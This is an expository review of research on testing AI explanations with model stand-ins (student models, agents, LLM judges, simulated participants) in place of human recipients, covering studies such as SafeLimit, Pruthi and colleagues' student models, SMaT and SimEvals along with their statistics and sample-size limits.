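# Model students as stand-ins for human recipients of explanations

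## What it means to test an explanation on a model instead of a person

Explainable AI is the branch of machine learning that tries to show people why a model produced a particular output. Some methods highlight the words that most influenced how the model classified a text. Others show similar past cases or state in a sentence which fact decided the output. To learn whether an explanation is useful, researchers usually show it to people and measure what they can then do. These studies are slow, so since about 2020 some researchers have instead shown explanations to a second machine-learning model and used its improvement to estimate how much a person would improve.

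Psychologists invented an app called SafeLimit for their experiments. It uses a person's weight, gender, alcohol units, drinking time and stomach fullness to predict whether they are over the legal limit for driving. Celar and Byrne (2023), in *How people reason with counterfactual and causal explanations for Artificial Intelligence decisions*, had people study sixteen of its predictions, each with an explanation. Some participants read counterfactual explanations, which describe a change that would have altered the prediction, such as that Elliot would have been over the limit had he drunk on an empty stomach. Others read causal explanations, which name the fact responsible, such as that Elliot was under the limit because he drank on a full stomach. Everyone then predicted the app's output for sixteen new people without seeing explanations. Bombassei De Bona, Dominici and colleagues (2024),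 in *Evaluating Explanations Through LLMs*, later ran the same study on seven language models.

One of those models might predict SafeLimit more accurately after the counterfactual sentences than after the causal ones. That result would not carry over to people, who rated the counterfactuals more helpful but predicted the app equally well with either kind. Before asking whether results from models carry over to people for explanations in general, we have to say what the person and the model are each doing.

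### Simulation accuracy, decision accuracy and satisfaction

A recipient is a person or model that receives an explanation and must act on it. A stand-in is a model that takes the place of a human recipient so that researchers can measure how useful an explanation is.

For a case x, write m(x) for the explained model's output, y(x) for the correct answer and r(x) for the recipient's answer. Simulation accuracy is the share of cases on which the recipient correctly predicts the explained model's output, r(x) = m(x). Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Explanations*, define it as the expected agreement between r(x) and m(x) on unseen cases. Decision accuracy is the share of cases on which the recipient answers correctly, r(x) = y(x). For either kind of accuracy, the explanation gain is the recipient's accuracy with the explanation minus its accuracy without it.

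Measuring the gain from explanations requires a comparison group that gets none. Celar and Byrne's experiment had no such group, but an earlier SafeLimit experiment did. *Features of Explainability* (Warren, Keane and Byrne, 2022) reports that people in that experiment correctly predicted the app's output in 63.6% of cases when they read counterfactuals, 61.4% when they read causal explanations, and 59.0% when they read only the outcome. The 4.6-point gain from counterfactuals was statistically significant, but the 2.4-point gain from causal explanations was not.

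If the explained model never errs, m(x) and y(x) are the same, so simulation accuracy and decision accuracy are equal. Once it errs, the two can move in opposite directions. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, used a simulated AI that classified 24 plates of food by fat content and got six wrong. The following example keeps those proportions, but the recipient's answers are invented. Without explanations, the recipient agrees with the AI on 15 of the 18 plates it classifies correctly and on 2 of the 6 it gets wrong, so simulation accuracy is 17 out of 24, or 71%. Each question has only two answers, so disagreeing with a wrong AI means being right, and decision accuracy is 15 + 4 = 19 out of 24, or 79%. A persuasive explanation then raises agreement to 17 of the 18 and all of the 6. Simulation accuracy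 rises to 96%, a gain of 25 points, while decision accuracy falls to 17 out of 24, a loss of 8 points.

The example assumes that the recipient gives the same answer to "what will the AI output?" and "what is right?". Someone who could foresee the AI's mistakes and overrule them would gain on both measures. Whether people do this depends a good deal on which question they are asked. Celar and Byrne ran a version in which SafeLimit was always wrong and its explanations fit its wrong outputs. Participants predicted its output in only 42% of cases, which is below chance. The other 58% of their predictions matched the correct blood-alcohol formula. They seem to have answered from what they already knew about drinking.

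Even with an app that was always right, the results depended on which question people were asked. Celar and Byrne found that counterfactual and causal explanations worked equally well when people had to predict the app's output. When a new set of people were asked whether they themselves would be prepared to drive, given the details on the screen, counterfactual explanations led to more accurate answers than causal ones. These results come from separate samples with separate tests, so they are weaker evidence than a direct comparison of the two questions would be. Still, a stand-in that only predicts the explained model's output might miss such a difference.

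Satisfaction is a third measure. In the study by Warren and colleagues, the counterfactual group was the most accurate, followed by the causal group and then the outcome-only group. On a satisfaction questionnaire, the counterfactual group again scored highest, but the causal group scored lowest. The causal group was significantly less satisfied than the counterfactual group, even though their accuracy was statistically indistinguishable. Buçinca and colleagues found a sharper conflict between preference and performance. People making their own decisions about the plates noticed the AI's errors better when it showed them similar plates than when it listed the ingredients it had recognised, yet they preferred and trusted the ingredient lists. When the task was to predict the AI, people preferred the similar plates. Plausibility, meaning how closely an explanation resembles the one a person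 would give, is different from all of these, since an explanation can sound human without making its reader any better at the task.

### Why researchers replace people

Saving on participants' pay is the obvious reason to test explanations on a model instead of people, and perhaps the weakest, at least for studies of the general public. Warren and colleagues paid £2.61 for a session of about 28 minutes, or around £330 for the 127 people whose answers they kept. The case is stronger for experts such as clinicians, who are hard to recruit and short of time. Bombassei De Bona and colleagues suggest that language models could screen an explanation tool before any clinician sees it. Their model study took about 76 hours of computation on a server with four graphics processors, but it needed no recruiting and had no dropouts.

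A stronger reason to test on models is that it is hard to get enough usable answers from people. Celar and Byrne calculated that they needed 171 people to have a 90% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect. For the experiment on people's own decisions, they kept 173 participants and discarded 85, some for failing attention or memory checks and some for holding such strong views on drink-driving that they might have answered every case alike. Many studies are far smaller. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) reports a user study with 28 volunteers, all students and mostly heavy users of language models. People also cannot study many examples. Pruthi and colleagues trained their models on thousands, whereas the human participants in an earlier study by Hase and Bansal saw 16 or 32. Pruthi and colleagues attribute the lack of significant differences between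 explanation methods in that study to this small number of examples.

Training a model by reward to write explanations takes a very large number of answers. The model writes explanations, a recipient uses them, and the model's parameters shift towards whatever raised the recipient's accuracy. A modest run of 1,000 updates, each scoring 64 explanations with ten answers apiece, needs 640,000 answers. SafeLimit participants gave 80 answers in a session, so at their pace the run would take 8,000 sessions, or some 3,700 hours of human work, and every update would have to wait for people to finish. A stand-in removes the wait, but its differences from people matter more here, because training reinforces anything that raises the stand-in's score, including features of an explanation that do nothing for a person. A stand-in good enough to compare three finished explanation types may therefore be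 a poor source of reward.

### Four kinds of stand-in

Researchers have used models in place of people in four rather different ways.

A student model is trained to reproduce the outputs of a teacher model, the model whose predictions need explaining. Pruthi and colleagues train one student on cases and teacher outputs alone, and another on the same data with explanations added. They then test both on new cases without explanations, to prevent label leakage, in which an explanation gives away the answer through some code or cue without conveying a reason. The explanation gain is the difference in how accurately the two students simulate the teacher. Pruthi and colleagues compare this to an applicant to graduate school who studies past admission decisions. The committee's comments are useful if they help the applicant predict later decisions. The most similar design with human participants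 is SafeLimit's, which also removes the explanations before the test.

An agent with explanations at test time can read the explanation while answering, as a doctor can read an AI's recommendation about the patient in the room. The agent may be a trained classifier or a language model, and it is meant to be as accurate as possible. Its score is therefore a better measure of how much usable information the explanation contains than of how much a tired or hurried person would take in.

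A language model used as a judge reads an explanation, an argument or a proposed solution and returns a verdict, such as a quality rating or a choice between two candidates, without having to do the task itself. *XAI-Arena* (2026) applies this method to the output of explainable-AI tools, citing earlier work in which language models' ratings correlated moderately to strongly with human ratings on subjective tasks. A judge that rates quality is the counterpart of the satisfaction questionnaire and has the same weakness. In Warren and colleagues' study, even a judge that perfectly copied human ratings would have ranked outcome-only descriptions above causal explanations, although people were more accurate with the causal explanations.

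A simulated participant is a language model prompted to answer a study's questions as a human participant would. Bombassei De Bona and colleagues built simulated participants that both rated explanations and predicted the app. Unlike the agent, a simulated participant should ideally make the mistakes humans make, so a more capable model is not necessarily a better one. Some researchers use simulated participants only to test a study's questions. *UnexpectedParrots* (2026) uses the models' written reasoning to check whether a question is open to misreading before any human answers it, and takes its findings from the human study.

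The same language model can fill each of the last three roles with different prompts, so readers can't tell from the statement "a language model evaluated the explanations" which human quantity the result estimates.

### What a valid stand-in might preserve

Accuracy on SafeLimit was about 59% with the outcome only, 61% with causal explanations, and 64% with counterfactual ones. A model student could match these results in one respect but not in others.

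The model student could match the level of the human scores, with its own close to 59, 61 and 64. Few applications need this, but a model that scores far too high creates a ceiling effect. If it scores 98 out of 100 without help, even a very good explanation can raise its score by at most two points.

A stand-in could match the size of the human gains while starting from the wrong level, with scores of 79, 81 and 84. Someone deciding whether a five-point improvement justifies the extra reading time needs at least the size of the gains to match. A stand-in scoring 70, 85 and 86 gets the size of the gains wrong but keeps the order of the explanation types, which is enough to pick the best of the three. Rank agreement measures how closely the model's order matches the human one. Researchers often express it as Spearman's correlation, which runs from −1 for a reversed order to 1 for an identical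 one. With three conditions and no ties, the only possible values are 1, 0.5, −0.5 and −1, and a stand-in that ordered the conditions at random would score 0.5 or better half the time.

Matching people's results on single items is harder for a stand-in than matching their average. In Celar and Byrne's experiment on people's own decisions, counterfactual explanations did better overall, but they led by more than five points on only eight of the sixteen cases, while causal explanations led on six. Counterfactuals did better for people who were under the limit, and causal explanations did better for people who were over it. A stand-in could reproduce the average result and miss this reversal.

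The remaining respect is whether a stand-in detects harmful explanations. If the comparison includes a condition without explanations, a stand-in that ranks all the conditions correctly will rank any explanation that lowers average accuracy below that condition. It may not detect an explanation that helps when the explained model is right and misleads when it is wrong, because the two effects can cancel in the average.

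Bombassei De Bona and colleagues make a coarser distinction between general alignment, where the model study reaches the same statistical conclusions as the human one, and absolute alignment, where the model gives similar ratings and answers. In *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, a benchmark of language models as study participants, Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026) argue that the ranking matters, not the raw scores. That seems right for choosing among candidate explanations, but it is too lenient for deciding whether to show doctors an explanation, where the size of the gain and the cases of harm matter more than which candidate ranked first.

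### When the order survives

A model can be wrong about every score and still rank explanations correctly. Kenny and colleagues give a condition under which this must happen. For each explanation type, call the model's mean score minus the human mean score its calibration error. For two types A and B,

model gap = human gap + (calibration error on A − calibration error on B).

If the two errors are equal they cancel, and the model's gap is exactly the human one, however large the errors are. If they differ, the order still holds as long as the difference between them is smaller in size than the human gap. Invented numbers show how this works:

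| | Score with A | Score with B | Calibration errors | Difference in errors | Gap (A − B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 64 | 61 | | | 3 |
| Model 1 | 90 | 85 | 26 and 24 | 2 | 5 |
| Model 2 | 90 | 92 | 26 and 31 | −5 | −2 |
| Model 3 | 90 | 80 | 26 and 19 | 7 | 10 |

Model 1 meets the condition, because 2 is smaller than 3, and it puts A first as people do. Model 2 misses the condition by two points and reverses the order. Model 3 also fails the condition, since 7 is larger than 3, but it still ranks A first because its errors differ in the same direction as the human scores, which widens the gap. The condition is therefore sufficient but not necessary for a model to get the order right.

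Error that varies from one explanation type to another can distort the ranking. A model that scores 26 points higher than people on every type leaves the ranking unchanged, but a model that uses a long table of numbers far better than people do, and reads plain sentences only slightly better, will overrate the table.

Checking the condition requires the human means, which the stand-in was supposed to make unnecessary, so researchers have to guess the human gap from earlier studies. In the SafeLimit experiment, the human means for counterfactual and causal explanations were 2.2 points apart, a difference that was not statistically significant. For the guarantee to hold there, a model's two calibration errors would have to lie within 2.2 points of each other. The guarantee is easiest to obtain when human results differ widely between explanation types, but in those cases a small human study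 could often have settled the question.

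## Student models and crowdworkers learning from highlighted words

To check whether student models rank explanations the way people do, a study has to measure both on the same task. Pruthi and colleagues did this with movie reviews. They compared several ways of highlighting words by how much each helped student models, then showed three of the highlight types to crowdworkers. The student models in the main comparison trained on 1,000 to 8,000 reviews, while the 30 crowdworkers saw 60 reviews each.

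### How a student takes in highlights

The teacher is a version of BERT, a language model that researchers often adapt to classification. It classifies reviews as positive or negative and gets 93.5% of them right. It first labels reviews that it did not see in training. The true labels are not used after that, so to score well, a student has to reproduce the teacher's mistakes as well as its correct answers.

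For each review, an explanation method then highlights the 10% of tokens (words or pieces of words) that it rates as most important to the teacher's output. One student trains with these highlights and another trains without them, and both then label new reviews that have no highlights. The explanation gain is the difference in their simulation accuracy.

A list of the teacher's internal weights would earn a perfect score as an explanation, because a student could copy them, but it wouldn't help people. Pruthi and colleagues rule this out by allowing only explanations that people can read and by including students whose architecture differs from the teacher's.

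A person can work out why a highlighted phrase matters, but the researchers have to decide how highlights change a student model's training, and they try two methods.

Attention regularisation acts on the student's attention, the weights that determine how much each word contributes when the network combines them. The weights over a review add up to 1. The researchers turn the highlights into a target that spreads nearly all the weight evenly over the highlighted words, and they add a penalty to the student's training loss:

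penalty = λ × KL(target ‖ student's attention).

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two distributions match and grows as they move apart, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. In a ten-word review with two highlighted words, the target puts about 0.5 on each highlighted word. A student that spreads its attention evenly, with 0.1 on every word, has a divergence of ln(0.5/0.1) = 1.61. If it instead puts 0.4 on each highlighted word, the divergence drops to ln(0.5/0.4) = 0.22. Training therefore pushes the student to attend to the highlighted words.

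In multitask learning, the student learns to predict the teacher's label and to mark the words the explanation highlighted, using the same internal representation of the text for both tasks. Learning to mark these words should improve the representation, and therefore the student's label predictions, but only if the words carry information about the label.

Pruthi and colleagues first tried both methods on highlights made by people. In one review, the annotator marked "they couldn't be more wrong" and "this is one to see", but not "unfunny and dreadfully boring", a phrase the reviewer attributes to newspaper critics and disagrees with. With 600 such reviews, attention regularisation raised accuracy from 75.5% to 81.5%, while multitask learning left it at 75.2%. With 1,200 reviews, attention regularisation gained 2.9 points and multitask learning 1.4. The more of the human markings the researchers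 deleted at random, the lower the student's accuracy tended to be (a correlation of −0.72). Students therefore do respond to the quality of highlights, at least in the sense of whether the right words are still marked.

Explanation gains tend to shrink as the training set grows. In a question-answering task with machine-made explanations, the best gain was 7.9 points with 250 training examples, 2.9 points with 4,000, and zero with 16,000. People see only a few dozen examples, so they might gain a great deal if they learned as these student models do. But even among student models, whether the gains grow as the training set gets smaller depends on the learning method. The multitask student gained nothing from 600 reviews because it first had to learn to mark words.

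### What the students gained

The main experiment compared seven methods of choosing the highlights, which selected very different words. LIME deletes words from a review, records how the teacher's output changes, and fits a simple linear model to the changes. Its choices overlapped by only 15% with the words to which the teacher gave most attention, compared with 10% for random choice. The closest pair, integrated gradients and layer conductance, overlapped by 49%. Integrated gradients adds up how sensitive the output is to each word as the input changes step by step from a blank to the real text, and layer conductance applies a similar idea inside the network.

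The table gives simulation accuracy in percent for three of the student settings and for the crowdworkers. The BERT student used attention regularisation. The BiLSTM, an older kind of network that reads a text word by word in both directions, has no attention mechanism and used multitask learning.

| Highlights | BERT, 1,000 reviews | BERT, 2,000 reviews | BiLSTM, 4,000 reviews | Crowdworkers, 40 explained reviews |
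|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.5 | 92.6 | 71.1 | no such group |
| Random | 90.6 | 92.4 | 75.8 | 75.0 |
| LIME | 91.3 | 92.6 | 77.1 | 68.0 |
| Attention | 93.9 | 95.2 | 78.1 | 69.0 |

Attention highlights helped most overall, adding 1.4 to 2.6 points over no highlights for the BERT-based students and up to 7 points for the BiLSTM. Integrated gradients came next, and LIME did little for the BERT-based students. Highlights that only encoded the teacher's answer, a control for label leakage, brought no consistent gain.

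Most of the 7-point gain seems to come from having an extra task, since random highlights raised the same BiLSTM from 71.1% to 75.8%. The attention highlights added only 2.3 points to that. Random highlights made little difference to the BERT students.

Attention highlights may also have performed best because attention regularisation feeds them directly into the student's own attention. Pruthi and colleagues reply that the BiLSTM has no attention to regularise and still did nearly as well with these highlights as with any others. The teacher's errors give another reason to take the result seriously. A student that knew only the true sentiment of every review would agree with the teacher about 93.5% of the time. The BERT student reached 95.2% with attention highlights, so it must have reproduced some of the teacher's mistakes.

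### Agreement among students

Pruthi and colleagues measured how stable the ranking of explanation types was, since a ranking that changed with every new student would not be useful. They used Kendall's rank correlation, which counts the pairs of explanation types that two rankings put in the same order, subtracts the pairs they put in opposite orders, and divides by the total number of pairs. A value of 0.52 means that the rankings agree on about 76% of pairs.

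Changing only the settings of one student, such as its size or learning rate, barely changed the ranking, with an average correlation of 0.95. Changing the learning method for the same student gave a correlation of 0.64. The average correlation was 0.52 across all 21 pairs of rankings from the seven workable combinations of four architectures and two learning methods.

Some rankings agreed less than the average suggests. The plain BiLSTM's ranking correlated at only 0.28 with that of the largest BERT student under multitask learning. It correlated better (0.76) with a ranking that involves no student and scores highlights by how little the teacher's output changes when only the highlighted words remain. That measure ranks LIME first, although LIME did little for the BERT students.

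Even a correlation of 1 among students would not be evidence about people. The students share a training procedure and thousands of examples, and the highlights affect them all through a loss function. A property of the highlights that helps any network trained this way will raise every student's score, and their agreement will look like confirmation. Pruthi and colleagues recommend averaging over many students, which removes the quirks of individual students but not a bias they share. They also recommend validating explanations with the intended users wherever possible.

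### Thirty crowdworkers

In the human study, each crowdworker saw 60 movie reviews. Forty came with the model's output and highlights, and for the other 20 the worker had to guess the output without highlights. The 30 workers formed three cohorts, whose highlights were chosen by attention, by LIME or at random. Average simulation accuracy was 69% in the attention cohort, 68% in the LIME cohort and 75% in the random cohort. None of the differences was significant (p = 0.14 for random against attention, 0.35 for random against LIME, and 0.87 for LIME against attention).

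The type of explanation that helped the student models most appeared to do worse than noise with the crowdworkers, but the two groups' tasks differed in several ways.

The workers had 40 explained examples, more than in Hase and Bansal's study but far fewer than the students had.

The model had misclassified half of the reviews shown to workers, compared with about 6.5% of those in the students' test. Pruthi and colleagues oversampled these errors so that workers would not just report the sentiment of the review. Someone who did that perfectly would score 93.5% on the students' test without knowing anything about the model, but only 50% on a set that is half errors. The workers scored 68% to 75%, well above 50%, which could mean that they learned something about the model's mistakes. It could also mean that many of the reviews the model misclassified are easy for people to misread too.

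Student models and crowdworkers also learn differently from highlighted words. Attention regularisation forces a student model's attention towards these words thousands of times. Workers can ignore them, and those who do look must still guess what rule connects the words to the output.

The human study also used random highlights as its control and had no group that saw no highlights, so an explanation gain can't be calculated from its results. Random highlights may not be neutral for people either. In *Testing the effectiveness of saliency-based explainability in NLP using randomized survey-based experiments* (2022), survey-takers judged classified sentences with important words highlighted. When the researchers altered the explanations so that they often highlighted words of negligible weight, people still tended to accept them. The researchers suspect that participants drew improbable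 links between the highlights and the predictions. A worker who finds a reason in random words might pay closer attention to the review, or might learn a false rule.

### What 200 judgments can detect

Ten workers with 20 test reviews each give 200 judgments per cohort. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between two cohorts at the usual 5% significance level, each cohort needs about

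n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2p(1 − p) / d²

judgments, where p is the typical accuracy and d is the gap. With p = 0.7 and n = 200, the smallest gap the study could reliably detect is about 13 points. The largest gain that attention highlights gave a BERT student was 2.6 points. With d = 0.026, n comes to about 4,900 judgments per cohort, or 245 workers where Pruthi and colleagues had ten.

That calculation treats the judgments as independent, but the workers differed in skill, and Pruthi and colleagues mention a large variance within each cohort. If the judgments were independent, the 7-point gap between random highlights and LIME would have a p-value of about 0.12, but the reported p-value is 0.35. This is consistent with a standard error of about 7.5 points for the gap, compared with 4.5 from the simple formula. With the larger standard error, the smallest detectable gap for that pair would be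 about 21 points.

Even with the simple formula, the confidence interval for people runs from attention highlights being 15 points worse than random ones to 3 points better. At 2,000 reviews, the BERT student did 2.8 points better with attention highlights than with random ones, near the top of that range. The human result therefore neither confirms nor refutes the student model as a stand-in, but attention highlights are unlikely to have given people a large advantage over random ones in this setting.

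But 2.6 points may not be the right gain to look for in people. The student's disagreements with the teacher fell from 7.4% to 4.8% of reviews, a cut of about a third. A person who starts at 70% and cuts errors by the same share would gain about 10.5 points, and detecting a gap that size takes only about 260 judgments per cohort, or 13 workers if workers did not differ. The study was either far too small or only somewhat too small, depending on how a student's gain should translate into a person's, which the framework doesn't specify.

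### Letting people query the model

Pruthi and colleagues speculated that people find it hard to simulate a model from a few fixed examples, and suggested letting them try out inputs of their own. Some of the same researchers did this the following year in *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (Arora, Pruthi and colleagues, 2021), using models that classify hotel reviews as genuine or fake. The two models, a BERT classifier and a linear model that adds up a weight for each word, scored 89.8% and 87.8%. People manage only about 60% on this task, so the participants had few opinions of their own to confuse with the model's output.

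Each participant worked through 20 training reviews and 10 test reviews in about 90 minutes, with one test review after every two training reviews so that they had less to remember. For each review, they first guessed the model's output, then edited the text to lower the model's confidence. In the training reviews, they could watch the output and the highlights change as they typed. With about 7.5 edits per review, each participant saw the model's response to about 225 different texts. The final sample was 173 people, in groups of about 25.

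The explanations hardly changed simulation accuracy. For the BERT classifier, it was 57.1% without explanations, 56.4% with LIME and 56.6% with integrated gradients. Highlights from a linear model trained to imitate BERT gave the highest accuracy, 60.5%, but this was not significantly better than no explanation. For the linear classifier, accuracy was 54.5% when people saw its word weights, compared with 53.1% without them.

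Arora and colleagues consider this a stronger negative result than earlier ones, since people had far more access to the model and still did not improve, even with a linear model, a type usually considered easy to interpret. That reading is fair for large effects, but not for effects of the size that the BERT students showed. Each group made 750 guesses (25 people on 30 reviews each), enough to detect a gap of about 7 points if participants did not differ, and all five confidence intervals for the effect of an explanation include a gain of 2.6 points. The accuracy figures also pool guesses from training and test reviews, because participants always guessed before they saw the highlights for that review. Guesses on the first training review could not benefit from explanations that participants had not yet seen, so the pooling dilutes any effect.

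Some explanations did help more than others in the editing task. Participants who had trained with the linear imitator's highlights and a list of its 20 strongest words for each class flipped 31.6% of BERT's predictions by editing the test reviews, compared with 12.4% for participants who had trained without explanations. Their edits lowered BERT's average confidence by 23.6 points, compared with 9.2. LIME and integrated gradients did not significantly improve test results, although integrated gradients did help during training, when the highlights were visible. The evidence is weaker for the linear classifier. Participants who had seen its weights reduced its confidence by about 3 points more than the control group. Arora and colleagues call this difference significant in their text, but the interval in their table, −0.2 to 6.0, includes zero.

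People evidently learned something about the model that simulation accuracy did not measure. A participant may know that the classifier treats "my family" as a sign of a fake review, and use that to fool it, without knowing how a hundred such signs combine to produce an output. The student test measures only the ability to combine signs into a prediction, so a student model could be a good guide to that human ability and miss the other. In this study, a student model was useful in a different role, since the linear model trained to imitate BERT supplied the best explanations.

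Integrated gradients beat LIME in the training edits, as it did in the BERT students' ranking. The match is weak because the datasets and measures differed, and the benefit was not significant once the highlights were gone. At the time, Arora and colleagues knew of no automated measure that had been shown to correlate with any human measure of explanation quality.

### Explanations optimised for a student

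If a student's accuracy measures the quality of an explanation, an obvious next step is to adjust the explanations to maximize that accuracy. *Learning to Scaffold* (Fernandes, Treviso and colleagues, 2022) does this with a method called Scaffold-Maximizing Training (SMaT). SMaT leaves the teacher unchanged and adjusts the explainer, a component that combines the teacher's attention heads (the parallel attention calculations inside the network) into one set of highlights. The explainer has an adjustable weight, φ, for each head, and the teacher for movie reviews has 48 heads.

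Two optimisations sit one inside the other. The inner one trains a student with parameters θ on the teacher's labels and on the current highlights:

θ*(φ) = the θ that minimises [simulation loss + β × mismatch with the highlights from φ].

The outer one then chooses the explainer's weights by how well that student copies the teacher on other examples, without access to highlights:

φ* = the φ that minimises the simulation loss of the student θ*(φ).

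Each change in φ alters what the student learns, so the outer step must compute how a small change in the highlights would have changed the trained student. Training a new student to the end for every adjustment would take too much computation, so Fernandes and colleagues alternate one training step for the student with one for the explainer, keeping the same student throughout.

Students trained on 500 reviews with SMaT highlights agreed with the teacher 91.5% of the time, compared with 81.7% for students without explanations and 84.8% for the best existing method. With 2,000 reviews, SMaT's advantage over no explanation was still 8 points. On CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, the gains were much smaller and fell from 1.9 points to 0.8 as the training set grew.

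The same experiments show how easily an explanation method's ranking can change when it is tested on student models. Integrated gradients was among the best methods for the students in Pruthi and colleagues' study. For Fernandes and colleagues' students, on the same collection of reviews, it was worse than no explanation at 1,000 reviews (81.8% against 83.4%). Gradient × input came second of seven conditions at 500 reviews and last at 1,000. Fernandes and colleagues suspect that their results differ from the earlier study's because they used the full set of importance scores, while the earlier study kept only the top-scoring words. For a person, that would be the difference between seeing every word shaded and seeing a few underlined, and there is no reason to expect people to react to that change as the students did.

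The evidence from people concerns plausibility rather than accuracy. On movie reviews in which annotators had marked their reasons, the SMaT highlights had an AUC of 0.73. AUC is the chance that a marked word gets a higher importance score than an unmarked one, so guessing gives 0.5. Plain averaging over all heads scored 0.68, and the single head that best matched the annotators scored 0.75. On translated sentences, where the task was to explain a quality score, SMaT did about as well as the best simple gradient method (0.66 against 0.67 for the source sentence, and 0.60 against 0.59 for the translation). For the photographs, three volunteers, all graduates or graduate students whom the researchers knew, ranked four unlabelled explanations by how well each matched the way they would explain a similar decision. They ranked SMaT first.

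Nobody in these tests had to predict the classifier's output. The tests also did not measure what Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, calls utility, which is whether an explanation helps people reach a goal, such as making more accurate decisions. Plausibility and utility can differ in the cases where an explanation matters most. Suppose a classifier calls the review about the supposedly boring film negative because it took the critics' opinion for the reviewer's. Highlighting "dreadfully boring" would help a person foresee this mistake. An annotator would mark "they couldn't be more wrong", so the useful highlight would score badly for plausibility. Highlights are most plausible when the classifier is right for the reasons a person would give, but then the person could probably have predicted its output without them.

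SMaT raised the student's score by up to ten points, but its effect on people's scores was not measured. The plausibility results offer some reassurance that the explainer did not drift towards highlights that only a network could use. They don't show that a person would simulate the classifier better with the optimised highlights than with ordinary ones. A study of that question would need several hundred judgments per group, even if people gained as much as the students did.

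### Later studies that measured people's accuracy

A few recent studies have optimised or selected explanations with the help of models and then measured how well people performed. Teneggi, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Explanations with Human Communication*, come closest to the missing test. They explain image classifiers with short lists of claims, such as which medical findings are present in a chest X-ray. One network, the speaker, produces the claims, and another, the listener, has to infer the classifier's output from the claims alone, without seeing the image. For each image, the method ranks candidate explanations by

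fidelity + α × (probability that the listener gives to the classifier's output),

where fidelity measures how many of the claims are true of the image and α sets how much the listener counts. The speaker then trains on these rankings, the listener trains on the speaker's new explanations, and the cycle repeats. In a user study, explanations developed with this method improved how accurately people inferred the classifier's output.

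That is evidence that tuning explanations to a model can also help people, but with a different task. The participants saw the explanation without the image, so they were decoding a message. *The Explanation Game* (Treviso and Martins, 2020), an earlier paper, also tests decoding, in a communication game where a "layperson", human or machine, must recover a classifier's output from an explanation. Arora and colleagues cite that work as having found attention-based explanations useful to people. A person who can decode an explanation of one X-ray has not necessarily learned how the classifier will label the next one, which is what the student test measures. Decoding also requires less memory than applying a lesson from 40 reviews to 20 new ones.

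In *Ultra Strong Machine Learning*, Ai, Langer and colleagues (2025) took the explanations away before testing people. Participants learned to find faults in electrical circuits by choosing the test that comes closest to ruling out half of the possible faults. One group studied only examples, another studied explanations written by a chain of language models, and a third studied short explanations by experts. All three groups then applied the strategy to 15 new problems, five on circuits, five on blocked water pipes and five on finding a number in an ordered list. Each choice scored between 0 and 1, depending on how much information it would yield. The study measured success by how much the explanations improved scores over studying examples alone.

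This study used a panel of language models to rate the explanations, so its result does not carry over directly to trained student models. The panel, whose criteria included depth and level of detail, preferred the machine-written explanations to hand-written templates that had improved people's performance in earlier studies. In the human trial, the machine-written explanations gave no advantage over learning alone. Only the experts' concise explanations helped, and only for participants who had started out with higher scores. Ai and colleagues call the results exploratory and suggest that a likely cause is how complex an explanation is relative to the difficulty of the task.

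## Agents trained on the information that study participants see

When a student model scores badly, the explanations it trained on may have been useless, or the student may have failed to apply a useful lesson to new cases. Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022) avoid this ambiguity in *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* by also giving the model explanations during the test. Their method, SimEvals (simulated evaluations), trains a model, called an agent, on the information that a participant in a planned user study would see. The agent's accuracy on new cases measures how well that information predicts the right answer. They propose using SimEvals to choose which explanations to test in a human study.

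### How an agent gets its score

The researcher starts with a use case, a question that an explanation is supposed to help people answer, and must be able to compute the correct answer for every item. Chen and colleagues use three questions: what the model will output for a given case, whether its output will rise if one feature increases, and whether it learned from faulty data.

For the question about the model's output, they use census records and a model that predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. Each observation pairs one person's record with an explanation of the model's output for that record, and the correct answer is that output. If the record has d features and the explanation gives each feature a weight, the agent receives 2d numbers. The agent is a small neural network that trains on up to 1,000 observations and is then tested on 250 new ones. Each explanation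 type gets its own agent, and one more agent trains on the records alone.

The agent learns how to use the explanation from the correct answers, much as participants learn from feedback in a practice round. Chen and colleagues consider this an improvement on earlier automated tests, in which researchers wrote the rule for using an explanation by hand.

Pruthi and colleagues removed the explanations before testing their student models, which guards against label leakage. An agent still has the explanations during the test, so if an explanation contains the answer, the agent can copy it and score 100%. The score therefore measures the information available at the moment of decision, including any leaked answer. This suits a study of fraud analysts, who see the explanation while deciding, but not a study of what people remember from explanations they have seen.

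### What Hase and Bansal found

For the question about the model's output, Chen and colleagues took their human results from Hase and Bansal (2020). *Evaluating Explainable AI* tested 32 undergraduates, all with some training in computer science or statistics. One classifier labelled excerpts from movie reviews as positive or negative, and another predicted income from census records.

The study compared five types of explanation. LIME gave weights to a few features. Anchors gave a rule under which the output would almost certainly stay the same. Prototype showed a similar known case. Decision Boundary showed a series of small edits that would flip the output. Composite combined the other four.

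Each participant took two tests. In the forward test, they studied 16 cases with the classifier's outputs, predicted the outputs for 16 or 32 new cases, studied the same 16 cases again with explanations added, and then predicted the outputs for the new cases again. They could not see explanations while predicting. In the counterfactual test, they saw a case, its output and an edited version, and predicted the output for the edited version, first without an explanation of the original case and then with one in view. One review read "Pretty much sucks, but has a funny moment or two", and the edit replaced "sucks" with "bothers". LIME gave positive weight to "funny" and "moment", which the edit did not change, so a reader could infer that the output would stay positive. Among the participants who saw LIME or Prototype explanations for this item, correct answers rose from three of six to five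 of six.

Hase and Bansal analysed the same 2,166 answers once by dataset and once by test. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, after people saw explanations.

| Explanation | Census records, both tests | Reviews, both tests | Forward test, both datasets | Counterfactual test, both datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | +11.3 | +1.0 | +5.7 | +5.3 |
| Anchors | +5.0 | +1.7 | +0.9 | +5.7 |
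| Prototype | +1.7 | +3.7 | −2.6 | +9.5 |
| Decision Boundary | +5.3 | −1.9 | −0.9 | +2.5 |
| Composite | +0.3 | +3.8 | −2.1 | +7.4 |

Only two of the 20 changes are statistically significant: LIME on census records (p = 0.014) and Prototype in the counterfactual test (p = 0.032). No explanation type made a significant difference in the forward test. With 20 comparisons at the 5% level, about one would be significant by chance. Neither p-value would remain significant after a standard correction, even one that covered only the ten comparisons in its half of the table.

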